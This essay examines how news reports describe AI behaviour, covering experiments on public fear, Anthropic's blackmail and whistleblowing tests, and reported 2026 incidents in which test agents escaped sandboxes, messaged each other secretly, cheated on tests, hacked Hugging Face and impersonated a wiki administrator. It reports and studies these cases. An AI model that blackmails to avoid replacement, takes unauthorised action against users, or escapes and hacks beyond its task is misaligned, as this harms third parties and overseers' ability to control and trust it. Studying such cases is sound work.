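*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* reports four such experiments, with 2,702 Americans in total. All participants read about Corion, an invented assistant that does calculations and summarises information. The researchers varied whether Corion was autonomous (able to govern itself) and whether it was sentient (able to sense and feel).

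The autonomous Corion "can turn themselves on at any time" and acts independently. In one example, a breeze cools the room, and Corion switches itself on, drops its calculations and starts reading about wind and heat. The non-autonomous Corion stays off until somebody needs a calculation. The sentient Corion feels intense pleasure at the breeze, while the non-sentient one feels nothing.

Afterwards people rated, on a seven-point scale, statements such as that robots and AIs may harm future generations. The published statistics imply these increases in perceived harm, in standard deviations (0.2 is conventionally a small effect):

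| Experiment | Participants | Autonomous Corion | Sentient Corion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 0.28 | Not tested |
| 2 | 256 | Not tested | 0.32 |
| 3 | 741 | 0.24 | No clear effect |
| 4 | 1,451 | 0.11 | No clear effect |

Describing an AI as more autonomous made AI in general seem more harmful in all three experiments that tested this. The effect was small, and it was smallest in the largest experiment, which should give the most precise estimate. The descriptions changed beliefs about Corion itself far more. In the first experiment, participants rated its autonomy at 12 out of 100 in one version and 75 in the other.

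A 63-point change in how autonomous one machine seemed raised fear of AI by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. A single verb in a news report is unlikely to change perceived autonomy nearly that much. If fear depends on autonomy in the same way for news stories, the verb's effect on fear would probably be very small, perhaps too small for an experiment with a few hundred readers to detect. Hou and her colleagues' results for language models would be consistent with that.

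But Corion is a mild character that uses its freedom to read about the weather. Autonomy may be much more frightening in a system that has just deleted a company's data. The questions were also about AI in general, and readers may have become warier of Corion than of AI as a whole.

The results for sentience suggest that describing an AI as having feelings could frighten people indirectly. In the second experiment, the text didn't mention autonomy, but readers rated the sentient Corion about 37 points more autonomous than the one without feelings, and they saw AI as more harmful. In the third and fourth experiments, the text always stated whether Corion was autonomous, and sentience no longer had a clear effect on perceived harm. The researchers think people who read about a machine with feelings assume it can also act for itself, and that this assumption alarms them. They add that the results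 may differ because news about AI had changed between the experiments, since the third took place after ChatGPT's launch.

If the first explanation is right, a reporter who uses a word like "desperate" could reduce the risk of misleading readers by saying plainly what the system could and could not do without a person.

More fear did not bring more support for bans on advanced AI. Describing Corion as autonomous had no detectable effect on support for bans in any of the experiments. Describing it as sentient raised support in the second experiment, lowered it in the third and made no difference in the fourth, so it probably has no consistent effect.

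### Headlines about extinction

Critics often argue that dramatic stories about AI draw attention away from the harm it already does and from the companies responsible. Hoes and Gilardi, at the University of Zurich, tested the claim about existing harm in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025).

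Some participants read five headlines, each with the opening lines of its story, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about AI's present problems or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines came from real stories, but the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of The New York Times so that the experiments would measure the effect of content rather than writing style.

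Headlines about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophes, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. When the third experiment used a ten-point scale, the increase was 0.31 points, a smaller share of the scale, and was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests.

The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read them thought such harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the difference just missed significance after correction. The third experiment, with 4,800 participants, found no such drop. Every group there thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. Similarly, Quinnipiac found that more people worry about misuse by humans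 than about autonomous agents.

Fear of one danger apparently adds to other fears more than it replaces them. The wardrobe experiment had a similar result for blame, since describing Justin Timberlake as the doer made people blame him more without making them blame Janet Jackson less. But Hoes and Gilardi measured concern about harms, not about companies, so critics could still be right that a story about a rogue machine draws attention away from its developer.

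The cause of the higher ratings is also in some doubt because the control group read nothing. The five headlines about extinction gave people information but also reminded them of the subject, and the reminder alone may have raised the ratings for a few minutes.

### Whole articles and single victims

Longer texts can have larger effects. In May 2024 researchers showed some American adults a mock news article of about 400 words on the benefits of AI, and others a parallel article on its risks. Both covered the same subjects, including health care, policing and schools. People who read about the risks expected AI's impact on jobs, health care and daily life to be 0.8 points worse, on a seven-point scale, than did a control group that read only a definition of AI. The article about benefits moved expectations 0.4 points in the other direction. Support for government regulation rose slightly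 after the article about risks and did not fall after the article about benefits.

These effects may be somewhat overstated. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but they couldn't apply that rule to the control group, which had no article. The final control group had 1,330 people, while the two article groups had 829 and 877. If the removed readers would also have been the hardest to persuade, removing them made the articles seem more persuasive than they were.

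Readers' concern also depends on which details a report includes, even when the danger is the same. In another experiment, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short story about one risk from AI, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes or the design of chemical weapons. One version of each story followed a single victim, and the other used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. Every story increased concern, but the stories about victims increased it more. Readers found them more vivid, and an analysis suggested that this explained the difference.

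The most effective story, about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was also the only one that described an imagined future instead of events from the news. A story can evidently be vivid without being true or describing a common danger.

Stories that use human-like words for AI tend to be vivid in other ways too, which makes the effect of the words hard to isolate. The PocketOS story had a named founder and a database destroyed in nine seconds, and would probably have alarmed many readers even without the phrase "goes rogue". A researcher who compared it with a dry report on database security would find that the PocketOS story caused more concern, and could wrongly attribute the difference to the human-like wording.

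### Giving readers the right degree of autonomy

All these experiments, like Hou and her colleagues' Doomsday packet, changed what people learned or which details they noticed. The Corion experiments also suggest why wording might matter. If people fear AI more when they believe it acts for itself, a phrase can frighten them by making a system seem more autonomous than it is, or falsely reassure them by making it seem less autonomous. Their belief about the system's autonomy can be checked against the facts.

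"Autonomous" can describe several behaviors that don't have to occur together. Corion switches itself on, chooses its own goals and acts without anyone's approval. The agent at PocketOS acted without approval, but it did not switch itself on or choose its own goals, and it was still working on a task for the company.

"Goes rogue" may suggest that a machine dropped its task and chose a new goal, which overstates the agent's autonomy. "A command issued under a valid token removed the volume" understates it. "While fixing a login problem, the software deleted the company's data without asking anyone" would convey about the right amount. This sentence describes the software as acting, which critics advise against, but it makes no claim about what the software wanted.

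The facts in a news report can affect readers' understanding as much as the choice of verb. A report that says an AI agent "went rogue" may still leave readers with an accurate picture if it explains who set the task, which permissions the agent had and what it did without approval. Readers will not get an accurate picture if the report leaves out that the agent acted without approval, even if it avoids all human-like language.

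Researchers could test this more directly than they have so far. They could ask people who have just read a news story whether somebody told the software to delete the data, whether it had started the task by itself, and whether it would have stopped if told to. Researchers could check the first two answers against the records of the incident, which they can't do with a rating of fear or a share of the blame. If readers of one version of the story were more afraid and also gave more correct answers, the extra fear would be a poor reason to reject that version's wording.

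## "Blackmail" and "snitch": two words from one model release

The words "blackmail" and "snitch" both spread in May 2025, when Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model. Both describe things the model did in test scenarios. Anthropic reported the tests and their results in detail in the model's system card, a document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities, failures and safety tests. Readers can therefore check how well each word fits what happened.

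### The blackmail test

Anthropic had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to the company's email. The emails implied that the company would soon replace the model with a new AI system, and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

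The model did this in 84% of runs even when the emails said the new system was more capable and had the same values, and more often when they implied its values were different. According to the system card, the model strongly preferred ethical methods, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. The testers therefore let it choose only between blackmailing the engineer and accepting its replacement.

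The system card also calls such extreme actions "rare and difficult to elicit". The 84% is consistent with this because it is the share of runs of a single scenario that Anthropic built to bring the behaviour out, not an estimate of how often the model would threaten somebody in ordinary use.

In June 2025 Anthropic published a larger study, *Agentic Misalignment*, of 16 models from several developers. Each model played "Alex", an email agent that could send messages without anyone's approval. In the main version, the researchers gave Alex the goal of serving American interests, but the emails showed the company moving towards a more global outlook. Kyle Johnson, a new executive, planned to replace Alex that day with a system that shared the new outlook. Johnson was also having an affair. In one test of this kind, Claude sent a message that ended, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information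 remains confidential."

The researchers ruled out alternatives to blackmail by including emails implying that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind, that nobody could reach the chief executive or the board in time, and that Johnson's likely successors agreed with the plan. This put all the misbehaviour into one category, which made it easier to count and to compare between models. The researchers also kept revising the scenario to make two of Anthropic's models more likely to misbehave. Models from several other companies blackmailed about as often.

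These are the results for eight of the models, as shares of 100 runs:

| Model | Conflicting goal and threat of replacement | Threat of replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 96% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 95% | 78% |
| Grok 3 Beta (xAI) | 80% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 80% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 15% | 0% |
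| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 0% |

For the right-hand column, the researchers gave the models no goal, and the emails said the new system had the same priorities as the old one. GPT-4.1 stopped blackmailing altogether, so its threats seem to have depended on the goal. Claude Opus 4's rate fell by only 10 points.

When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone. With both in place, a direct instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage cut Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%, so the instruction helped but did not reliably prevent blackmail.

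### Whether the model treated the test as real

Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. To check this, Anthropic's researchers ran a version in which Claude Opus 4 first had to consider whether it was in a test or in real use. In 500 runs, it wrote that the situation was real 21.4% of the time and that it was a test 64.8% of the time. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it called the situation real and in 6.5% of those where it called it a test.

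Anthropic suggests that its tests may therefore understate how often models would misbehave in realistic situations. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because the researchers did not randomly assign which runs the model would treat as real. Whatever led it to write that the emails were real in some runs may also have led it to blackmail. Anthropic also warns that what a model writes about its situation may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

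Simply asking the question seems to have made the model blackmail much less often. Based on the percentages, it blackmailed in between 16% and 30% of the 500 runs, compared with at least 86% when the researchers did not ask.

In a later experiment, reported in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate of 0% on the original scenario. The rate rose to about 7% when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, so recognising the test explains part of the newer model's good score. But 7% is still far below Claude Opus 4's rate, so unless the suppression was very incomplete, Sonnet 4.5 was also less prone to blackmail.

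### Why it happened, and how newer models do

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the blackmail mainly to a gap in training. The safety examples Anthropic used to train the Claude 4 models were nearly all ordinary chats, with no tools such as email. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the unfamiliar scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way stories about AI often go.

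Two findings support this explanation. In a related test, a Claude model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A model also misbehaved less after the researchers trained it on invented stories about AI systems that behave well, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic released in October 2025, has scored zero on the test. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on scenarios much like the test, and Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training scenarios. Later models did not receive that training, so their scores are better evidence of a general improvement. However, the training text of models trained after June 2025 may include descriptions of the famous scenario.

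The kind of example mattered too. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI passed up a similar temptation, and its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the transcripts also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A news report that "Claude blackmails people" is therefore wrong about the models Anthropic sells now, whether or not "blackmails" is the right verb.

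### Four headlines

Four news articles left some context out of their headlines and gave it further down. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) mentioned the fictional emails later in the article. In Fortune, the headline of *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair* (Nolan, 2025) continued "to avoid being shut down", and the summary at the top mentioned a "fictional test". The Decoder's headline was "Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced", and its opening sentence mentioned tests. PC Gamer put the 84% figure in its headline and wrote later that it "requires context".

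Three of these headlines named Anthropic, but none mentioned a test. Anyone who read only The Decoder's headline could reasonably conclude that a real engineer had received a threat. All four articles did mention the test, so the problem mainly affected people who read only the headlines.

The tense of the verb also matters. "Blackmailed" describes something that happened, while PC Gamer's "will resort to blackmail" is a prediction. Nolan's opening sentence describes a habit, saying that the model "often resorts to blackmail" when somebody threatens to replace it. But "often" is true only in the fictional scenario Anthropic had set up, which Nolan explains in the next sentence.

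Coverage of the June study was similarly mixed. Fortune noted that Anthropic had set up the tests to force certain behaviour. VentureBeat wrote that the models "deliberately chose harmful actions", and that leading models had blackmail rates between 65% and 96%. Anthropic's chart shows five of the 16 models below that range, including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick. Leaving them out exaggerated the result more than the wording did. The reporter's "deliberately" echoed Anthropic's researchers, who had written that the models "intentionally choose harmful actions".

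Mentioning the test takes only a few words. Salib (2025), in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, used "blackmailed" but began the sentence with "In recent simulations". Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, asked what the right word for such a result would be, and the question included both "blackmail" and "during a safety test".

### Chimpanzees, actors and desserts

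Other critics object to the tests as well as the reports. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on whether AI systems "scheme" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe once signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan, and many people took this as proof of language. The excitement faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted everything another chimpanzee signed, and found that its trainers had been prompting it without realising.

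Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, see the same weaknesses in the AI research. They think researchers rely too much on striking anecdotes, often run studies without control conditions, have no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describe the results in mental language that the evidence does not justify. They stress that they want better methods because they take the danger seriously.

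They say the blackmail scenario shows that models can produce harmful behaviour but reveals little about how often they would do so in a less contrived situation. That is right, and Anthropic's researchers themselves wrote that nothing in their results suggested that models tend to blackmail people spontaneously. They also raised a possible problem, which they called a "Chekhov's gun" effect. The emails put the affair and the replacement side by side, and a model may tend to use whatever it is given, just as a gun shown in the first act of a play is expected to be fired later.

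The complaint about control conditions fits some of the other research better than it fits *Agentic Misalignment*, which had a control condition. Summerfield and colleagues also suggest that the alarming part of many studies is the cover story. If a researcher told a model to recommend one dessert and also told it that another was better, the model might waver between them, and nobody would be alarmed. This is a good objection to tests that give a model contradictory instructions, but it is weaker against the blackmail results, because nobody instructed the models to threaten anyone, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 86% of runs even without an assigned goal.

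The critics' best example is an older story about GPT-4, an OpenAI model. In the usual version, the model could not solve a visual puzzle meant to keep out bots, so it hired a worker through TaskRabbit and claimed to have a visual impairment. This appears to be the event behind "the system lied", the phrase that Shardlow and colleagues took from a news story. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the usual version leaves out that the researchers had told the model to hire a person, given it an account and a false name, and operated the website on its behalf.

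"Lied" is fairly accurate here, because the model made up the impairment. But the impression that the model thought of recruiting a human by itself is misleading. OpenAI's system card left out the researchers' instructions and help, so a journalist who relied on it could choose verbs carefully and still mislead readers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 described how the testers had narrowed the options, so reporters could include that in their stories.

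A Quanta Magazine essay goes further and concludes that there is no reason to fear that AI will trick people to avoid a shutdown unless people tell it to. The essay bases this partly on another test, in which researchers told a chatbot to pursue a goal at all costs. That conclusion seems to conflict with the version of the blackmail test that gave the model no goal, although the emails in that version drew the model's attention to its replacement.

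A related objection is that the model was only playing a part. Summerfield and colleagues compare it to an actor, whose willingness to betray friends on stage is little evidence of how the actor behaves at home. Kutasov and colleagues' explanation, that the model was continuing a dramatic story, partly supports this. But an AI agent that plays a villain at work can send a real email. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist whom Quanta Magazine quotes as a sceptic, grants that an agent with access to a bank account could do catastrophic damage "even if they're just role-playing".

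### How well "blackmail" fits

"Blackmail" accurately describes what the models did, because the message made a demand and threatened to reveal a secret if the executive refused. The word is also more precise than "misbehaved" or "produced harmful output", which would also cover harmful messages that were not blackmail. In one run, for example, Claude Sonnet 3.6 emailed the executive's wife about the affair, and in another, Gemini 2.5 Flash told all the employees.

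Readers can't learn from the word "blackmail" whether it happened in a test or who was responsible, so the headline is at fault if it leaves these out. If the headline names Anthropic, readers learn who made the model, but only a mention of the test lets them know that Anthropic also invented the company, the engineer and the affair.

For predicting what such systems will do next, the most misleading part of the coverage was the 84% figure quoted without its scenario. Anthropic said in June 2025 that it had seen no such behaviour in real use. Lynch and colleagues describe the closest real case since then. After a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used software library, rejected an AI agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on the volunteer to get the decision reversed. This was coercion through the volunteer's reputation, though it involved no secret. Readers who took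 the 2025 headlines as a warning about what agents might do would have been better prepared for this case than those who dismissed them as theatre.

"Blackmail" implies an intention, and whether a model can have one is a question for philosophers as much as for reporters. The phrase "to avoid being shut down" also attributes a specific motive to the model, a wish to survive. Anthropic's researchers do not know whether that was the motive, but they suspect a mixture of self-preservation, poor reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the set-up. In another of their experiments, all 16 models leaked confidential documents at least occasionally when nothing threatened them, so a threat to survival is not necessary for this kind of harm.

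On this point, The Decoder's headline was the most carefully worded of the four. "After learning it might be replaced" gives the order of events without stating a motive. The headline would have had few faults if it had begun with "in a test".

### From a fraud test to "ratting"

"Snitch" came from tests in which Claude Opus 4 reported wrongdoing by the people it worked for. According to the system card, it frequently locked users out of systems or emailed journalists and law-enforcement officials when the scenario involved very serious misconduct, the model could use tools such as a command line, and its instructions encouraged it to take initiative.

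In the published example, the model worked for an invented pharmaceutical company and found evidence that executives planned to hide 55 serious adverse events from regulators and falsely report three patients' deaths as unrelated to the drug. It emailed the US Food and Drug Administration and a government inspector's office, and copied in the news organisation ProPublica. The testers had told it to follow its conscience even if that went against normal procedure. Anthropic saw similar but somewhat less extreme actions with subtler instructions, and warned that the behaviour could misfire if users gave the model incomplete or misleading information.

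Most people heard about this from a post on X by Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic. Bowman wrote that if the model "thinks you're doing something egregiously immoral", it would contact the press and regulators and try to lock you out of your systems. VentureBeat described the angry response and called the behaviour a "ratting" mode. One developer wrote that "nobody likes a rat", and another promised never to give the model access to their computer.

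Bowman then edited the post to say that the behaviour required unusual instructions and unlimited access to tools, and that the model would try to "whistleblow". Bowman later deleted the original, saying that people were taking it out of context and that the behaviour was "not possible in normal usage". VentureBeat also issued a correction because it had first called the behaviour a "feature", which suggested that Anthropic had designed it.

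The post that started the alarm did not contain "snitch" or "rat", so banning "snitch" would not have prevented it. Apart from "thinks", the post used plain verbs such as "contact" and "lock out". It frightened people because it left out the instructions and tools the model had been given, and perhaps because it said "you". A reader who uses Claude to write emails would naturally picture it sending a report to the police from their own laptop.

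Other companies' models behaved the same way, though the reports gave the impression that only Claude did. One commentator on X said the affair made them root a little more for OpenAI. thezvi's *Claude 4 You* collects examples of users who quickly got OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and xAI's Grok-3-mini to do the same thing, and somebody soon made a benchmark called SnitchBench. Dubach's *Your AI Assistant Might Rat You Out* reports that the programmer Simon Willison gave models evidence of fraud and an email tool, and concluded that "they pretty much all will" report it. These results suggest that "not possible in normal usage" was somewhat too reassuring, since outsiders reproduced the behaviour within days.

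David Manheim, quoted by thezvi, compared Anthropic to a car company that is the only one to publish how many people its cars kill. Such a company would look the most dangerous whether or not it was. If journalists attach words like "snitch" only to the company that publishes its tests, other companies have a reason to publish less.

### Reporting wrongdoing in 2026

Lynch and colleagues tested the behaviour again with newer models and a more elaborate story. In it, a fictional version of Anthropic is about to announce that a new model resists a certain kind of attack, but the company's AI assistant finds older results suggesting that the model fails against a much weaker version of that attack. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5, as the assistant, raised the problem with the team and then with the company's leaders, who said they had looked into it and were confident in the result.

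The assistant accepted this at first. After the launch, an employee resigned and the older results disappeared. The assistant then tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. It then gave evidence to a hesitant junior employee, explained how a person could get the information out, and helped her word a post to researchers at other companies so that it would look like an ordinary technical question.

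Such direct leaks were rare. Across 13 models, a model sent confidential information out of the company by itself in nine of 260 runs (about 3.5%), and no model did so in more than three of its 20 runs. These figures exclude coaching an employee, which the researchers could not score reliably by computer. They caution against ranking models by these results because they developed the scenario by trying it on some models more than others. They published all the transcripts, which partly meets the standard that Summerfield and colleagues had asked for.

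The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) began its story on this test by reporting that Claude had "disobeyed the company's chief executive in a research scenario". "Disobeyed" is a human verb, but readers learn in the same sentence that this was a test, and in the next that the model's instructions were to "do the right thing" and that the chief executive was fictional. The story also reported doubts about tests of this kind, and the lead researcher's answer that the findings still expose serious gaps in control and accountability. It is clearly better than the headlines of May 2025, even though it still uses human words.

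Another scenario from Lynch and colleagues shows why "snitch" is a poor name for a kind of model. An assistant on a company founder's laptop finds signs that the founder took $35,000 before closing the business. In 13 of 20 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 created or altered records in ways that could hide the evidence. But in at least one run, it warned the investors after the founder had told it to stop acting. Someone might call the same model an accomplice or a snitch, depending on which run they saw.

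### "Snitch" or "whistleblow"

Snitches and whistleblowers both report somebody's wrongdoing. "Snitch" is disapproving and suggests a petty offence and a broken loyalty, while "whistleblow" is approving and suggests a serious offence and a good conscience. People who read that an AI might snitch imagine it reporting them, but if they read that it might blow the whistle, they imagine it protecting them.

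Both words imply that there was wrongdoing to report. That was true in Anthropic's test, because the testers had written fraud into the story, but it may not be true elsewhere. One of the developers who complained on X joked about a model mistaking a spicy mayonnaise recipe for something dangerous. If a model emailed the police about a recipe like that, the word "whistleblow" would make a false accusation sound admirable.

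Although "whistleblowing" is an approving word, AI companies do not necessarily want their models to do it. OpenAI's published rules prohibit its models from whistleblowing on their own initiative. Under Anthropic's rules, Claude should raise concerns or decline to continue. Lynch and colleagues read both sets of rules as favouring refusal over unauthorised action, partly because a model that is wrong about its user's guilt can do serious and irreversible harm.

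"Snitch" has more faults of its own than "blackmail" when judged by the same five questions. It correctly conveys that the model reported somebody, but it makes the false reporting of deaths in the pharmaceutical test sound minor. It leads people to expect reports about everyday misdeeds, which the tests did not show. It draws attention to the model's disloyalty and away from whoever gave the model its tools and told it to act on its conscience. It also hints at spite, for which there is no evidence. Mentioning the test would correct only some of these faults.

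"Whistleblow" conveys the seriousness of the offence better than "snitch" does, but it still implies a motive. "Reported" is just as short and avoids both judgements. A sentence such as "In a test, Anthropic's model emailed regulators about apparent fraud after testers told it to follow its conscience" still describes the software as acting, but it lets readers decide whether they would want an assistant like that.

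## "Going rogue": how the security incidents of 2026 were reported

In the security incidents of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of real organisations while taking part in tests. Adding "in a test" to headlines about these incidents could therefore have misled readers, though it would have fixed most of the "blackmail" headlines.

### What the companies reported

The largest incident happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. Each agent had to break into a practice program and retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents had no approved internet access and no permission to communicate with one another. They also ran without some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products, because the company wanted to measure the models' full capabilities.

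Some agents got stuck and found a way to leave messages for one another inside OpenAI's network. They also got onto the internet and looked for the answers to the test. They broke into Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face told the police about the attack before it knew whose models were responsible.

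The agents gained nothing by it. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating. Some had read that the grading program might also check their method, though OpenAI's version did not.

OpenAI also describes its own failures. It had software that monitors what models write while they reason, but did not run it on these tests. It says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using the message board, but the managers who handled a related outage in July did not know the board existed.

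Anthropic then searched its own records and disclosed three cases on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September it added a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In all four, Claude was doing a similar exercise and had been told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

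- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target.
- An unreleased research model broke into a company's systems, then stopped when it concluded that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

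Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own tests. The testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

### "Hacked"

Of the three words that dominated the headlines, "hacked" is the most accurate. Moon (2026) used it without "rogue" in an article for the technology site Engadget, *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own*. "Hacked" means getting into a computer system without permission, and both companies confirmed that this happened. The word is correct whether or not a model can intend anything. Used with the name of a real company, it also shows that the damage was outside the test.

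"On their own" is correct in that nobody told the models to enter Hugging Face. But OpenAI had told them to hack something, and few readers would guess that from the headline. Readers who imagine a chatbot leaving an ordinary conversation to attack a company will expect the wrong behavior from such systems.

Other outlets described OpenAI itself as the attacker. ITPro's headline was *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, and Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* refers to "OpenAI's cyberattack against Hugging Face". This wording is close to what Bender and Inie recommend, which is to assign agency to people and never to systems. It makes clear which company was involved, but it also suggests that OpenAI attacked Hugging Face deliberately. The security expert Marcus Hutchins, quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, pointed out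 that the law on hacking depends on whether somebody did it knowingly. Avoiding agentive wording for the AI can therefore also mislead readers about responsibility, by implying a human decision that nobody made.

### "Escaped"

In computer security, a program "escapes" when it gets out of the isolated space that engineers built to hold it. Engineers can use the word without thinking of a motive, just as a plumber can say that gas has escaped, but other readers are more likely to picture a prisoner who wants to be free.

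In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI said that the agents went online to solve the test problem, and then worked out that Hugging Face might have the solutions. Nothing in OpenAI's reports suggests that they wanted to be free of the company. They had no plan to hack Hugging Face when they broke out, and OpenAI was testing them at that point, not training them. CNBC's headline, as quoted by Straight Arrow, got both points wrong: "OpenAI cyber models broke out of training environment to hack Hugging Face".

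"Escaped" is accurate only if the models got past a barrier. OpenAI's agents did, but Claude used an internet connection that someone had left open by mistake, and at the AI Security Institute the testers had opened the connection themselves. Anthropic drew this distinction on 30 July, when it said that Claude had not deliberately tried to escape but that OpenAI's models "had escaped". This was a fair account of how each set of models got online, but it also made Anthropic's incidents sound milder than its competitor's. How Claude reached the internet would probably have made little difference to the owners of the 15 systems that installed its malicious package.

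### "Rogue"

The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Infosecurity Magazine published *OpenAI Claims Its AI Models Went Rogue and Hacked Another Company* (Palmer, 2026). The headline attributes the word "rogue" to OpenAI, but the disclosure does not contain it. *Rogue AI models exploited zero-day flaw to hack Hugging Face, OpenAI reveals* (Selane, 2026) used the word as an adjective, which makes it sound like a permanent trait. CBS News used only "hack" in its headline, *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI*, but its summary said that the model "went rogue". By October the word was familiar enough for Battelle (2026) to mention "swarms of rogue agents" in *The AI Narrative Has Shifted* without explaining the phrase.

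"Rogue" implies disobedience, which is close to accurate for some of OpenAI's agents. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who read both investigation reports, writes that the agents were instructed to use only the software flaw they had been given and warned that they would fail otherwise. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". OpenAI also found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and passwords that might be useful to the group.

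*Fragments* (2026) quotes an interview in which the podcaster Ezra Klein says the agents never asked anyone at OpenAI for permission. The omission is more striking because, by OpenAI's account, the agents did ask one another. Before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, one agent paused and wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation.

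"Rogue" fits Anthropic's incidents much less well. None of the instructions specified which systems were off limits, and Anthropic found no sign that any of the models pursued a goal beyond the exercise. Reporters who used the same word for both companies' incidents obscured this difference.

Calling the models "rogue" also suggests that the company behaved properly, just as a bank that blames its losses on a rogue trader implies that the rest of the bank did. But OpenAI had reduced the safeguards, left its monitors off and missed early signs. When it later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, it found that the models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. Readers told that the models are "rogue" would not expect a change in the set-up to make such a large difference.

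Booth's headline for TIME, "How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model", is at least as frightening as "went rogue", and its subject is OpenAI. Collins (2026), in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, describes both the agent and the company as acting, since the agent hijacked the forum and the company hid it. Neither headline supports the idea that describing an AI system as acting must take the blame off its developer.

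Archer (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, and Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, both object to the word "rogue" but accept that the systems are dangerous. Moody calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that is good for clickbait, but also writes that agents were "evading containment" and "impersonated humans" on the German wiki. An agent there had made an account whose name looked the same as an administrator's but contained one Cyrillic letter. "Impersonated" implies an intention to deceive, but it would be hard to find a plain word that is equally informative.

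### Philip, Alexander and the message board

The argument intensified after 29 August, when Patel (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, set out to retell the two investigation reports (38 and 91 pages) "in plain English". In Patel's version, three "secret AI civilizations" rose and fell inside OpenAI while people there remained mostly unaware of "the scope of the conspiracy". About 1,200 agents in the second civilization sent more than 70,000 messages. Patel compares the agent that started its message board to Philip of Macedon and that agent's successor to Alexander the Great.

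Some of these phrases are much more dramatic than the events they describe. The first civilization "got wiped out" when OpenAI's staff rebuilt a server after an outage, which happened to clear the messages. Other phrases are more accurate. The third group took over "part of OpenAI itself" in the sense that agents gained full administrator access to a set of the company's research computers. Patel notes that "collective" was the agents' own word.

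Patel also describes agents that found the message board as "giddy with excitement". The evidence is text such as "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". A language model can produce excited text like this whether or not it feels anything, so Patel's wording goes beyond the evidence on the last of the five questions, whether the system has feelings.

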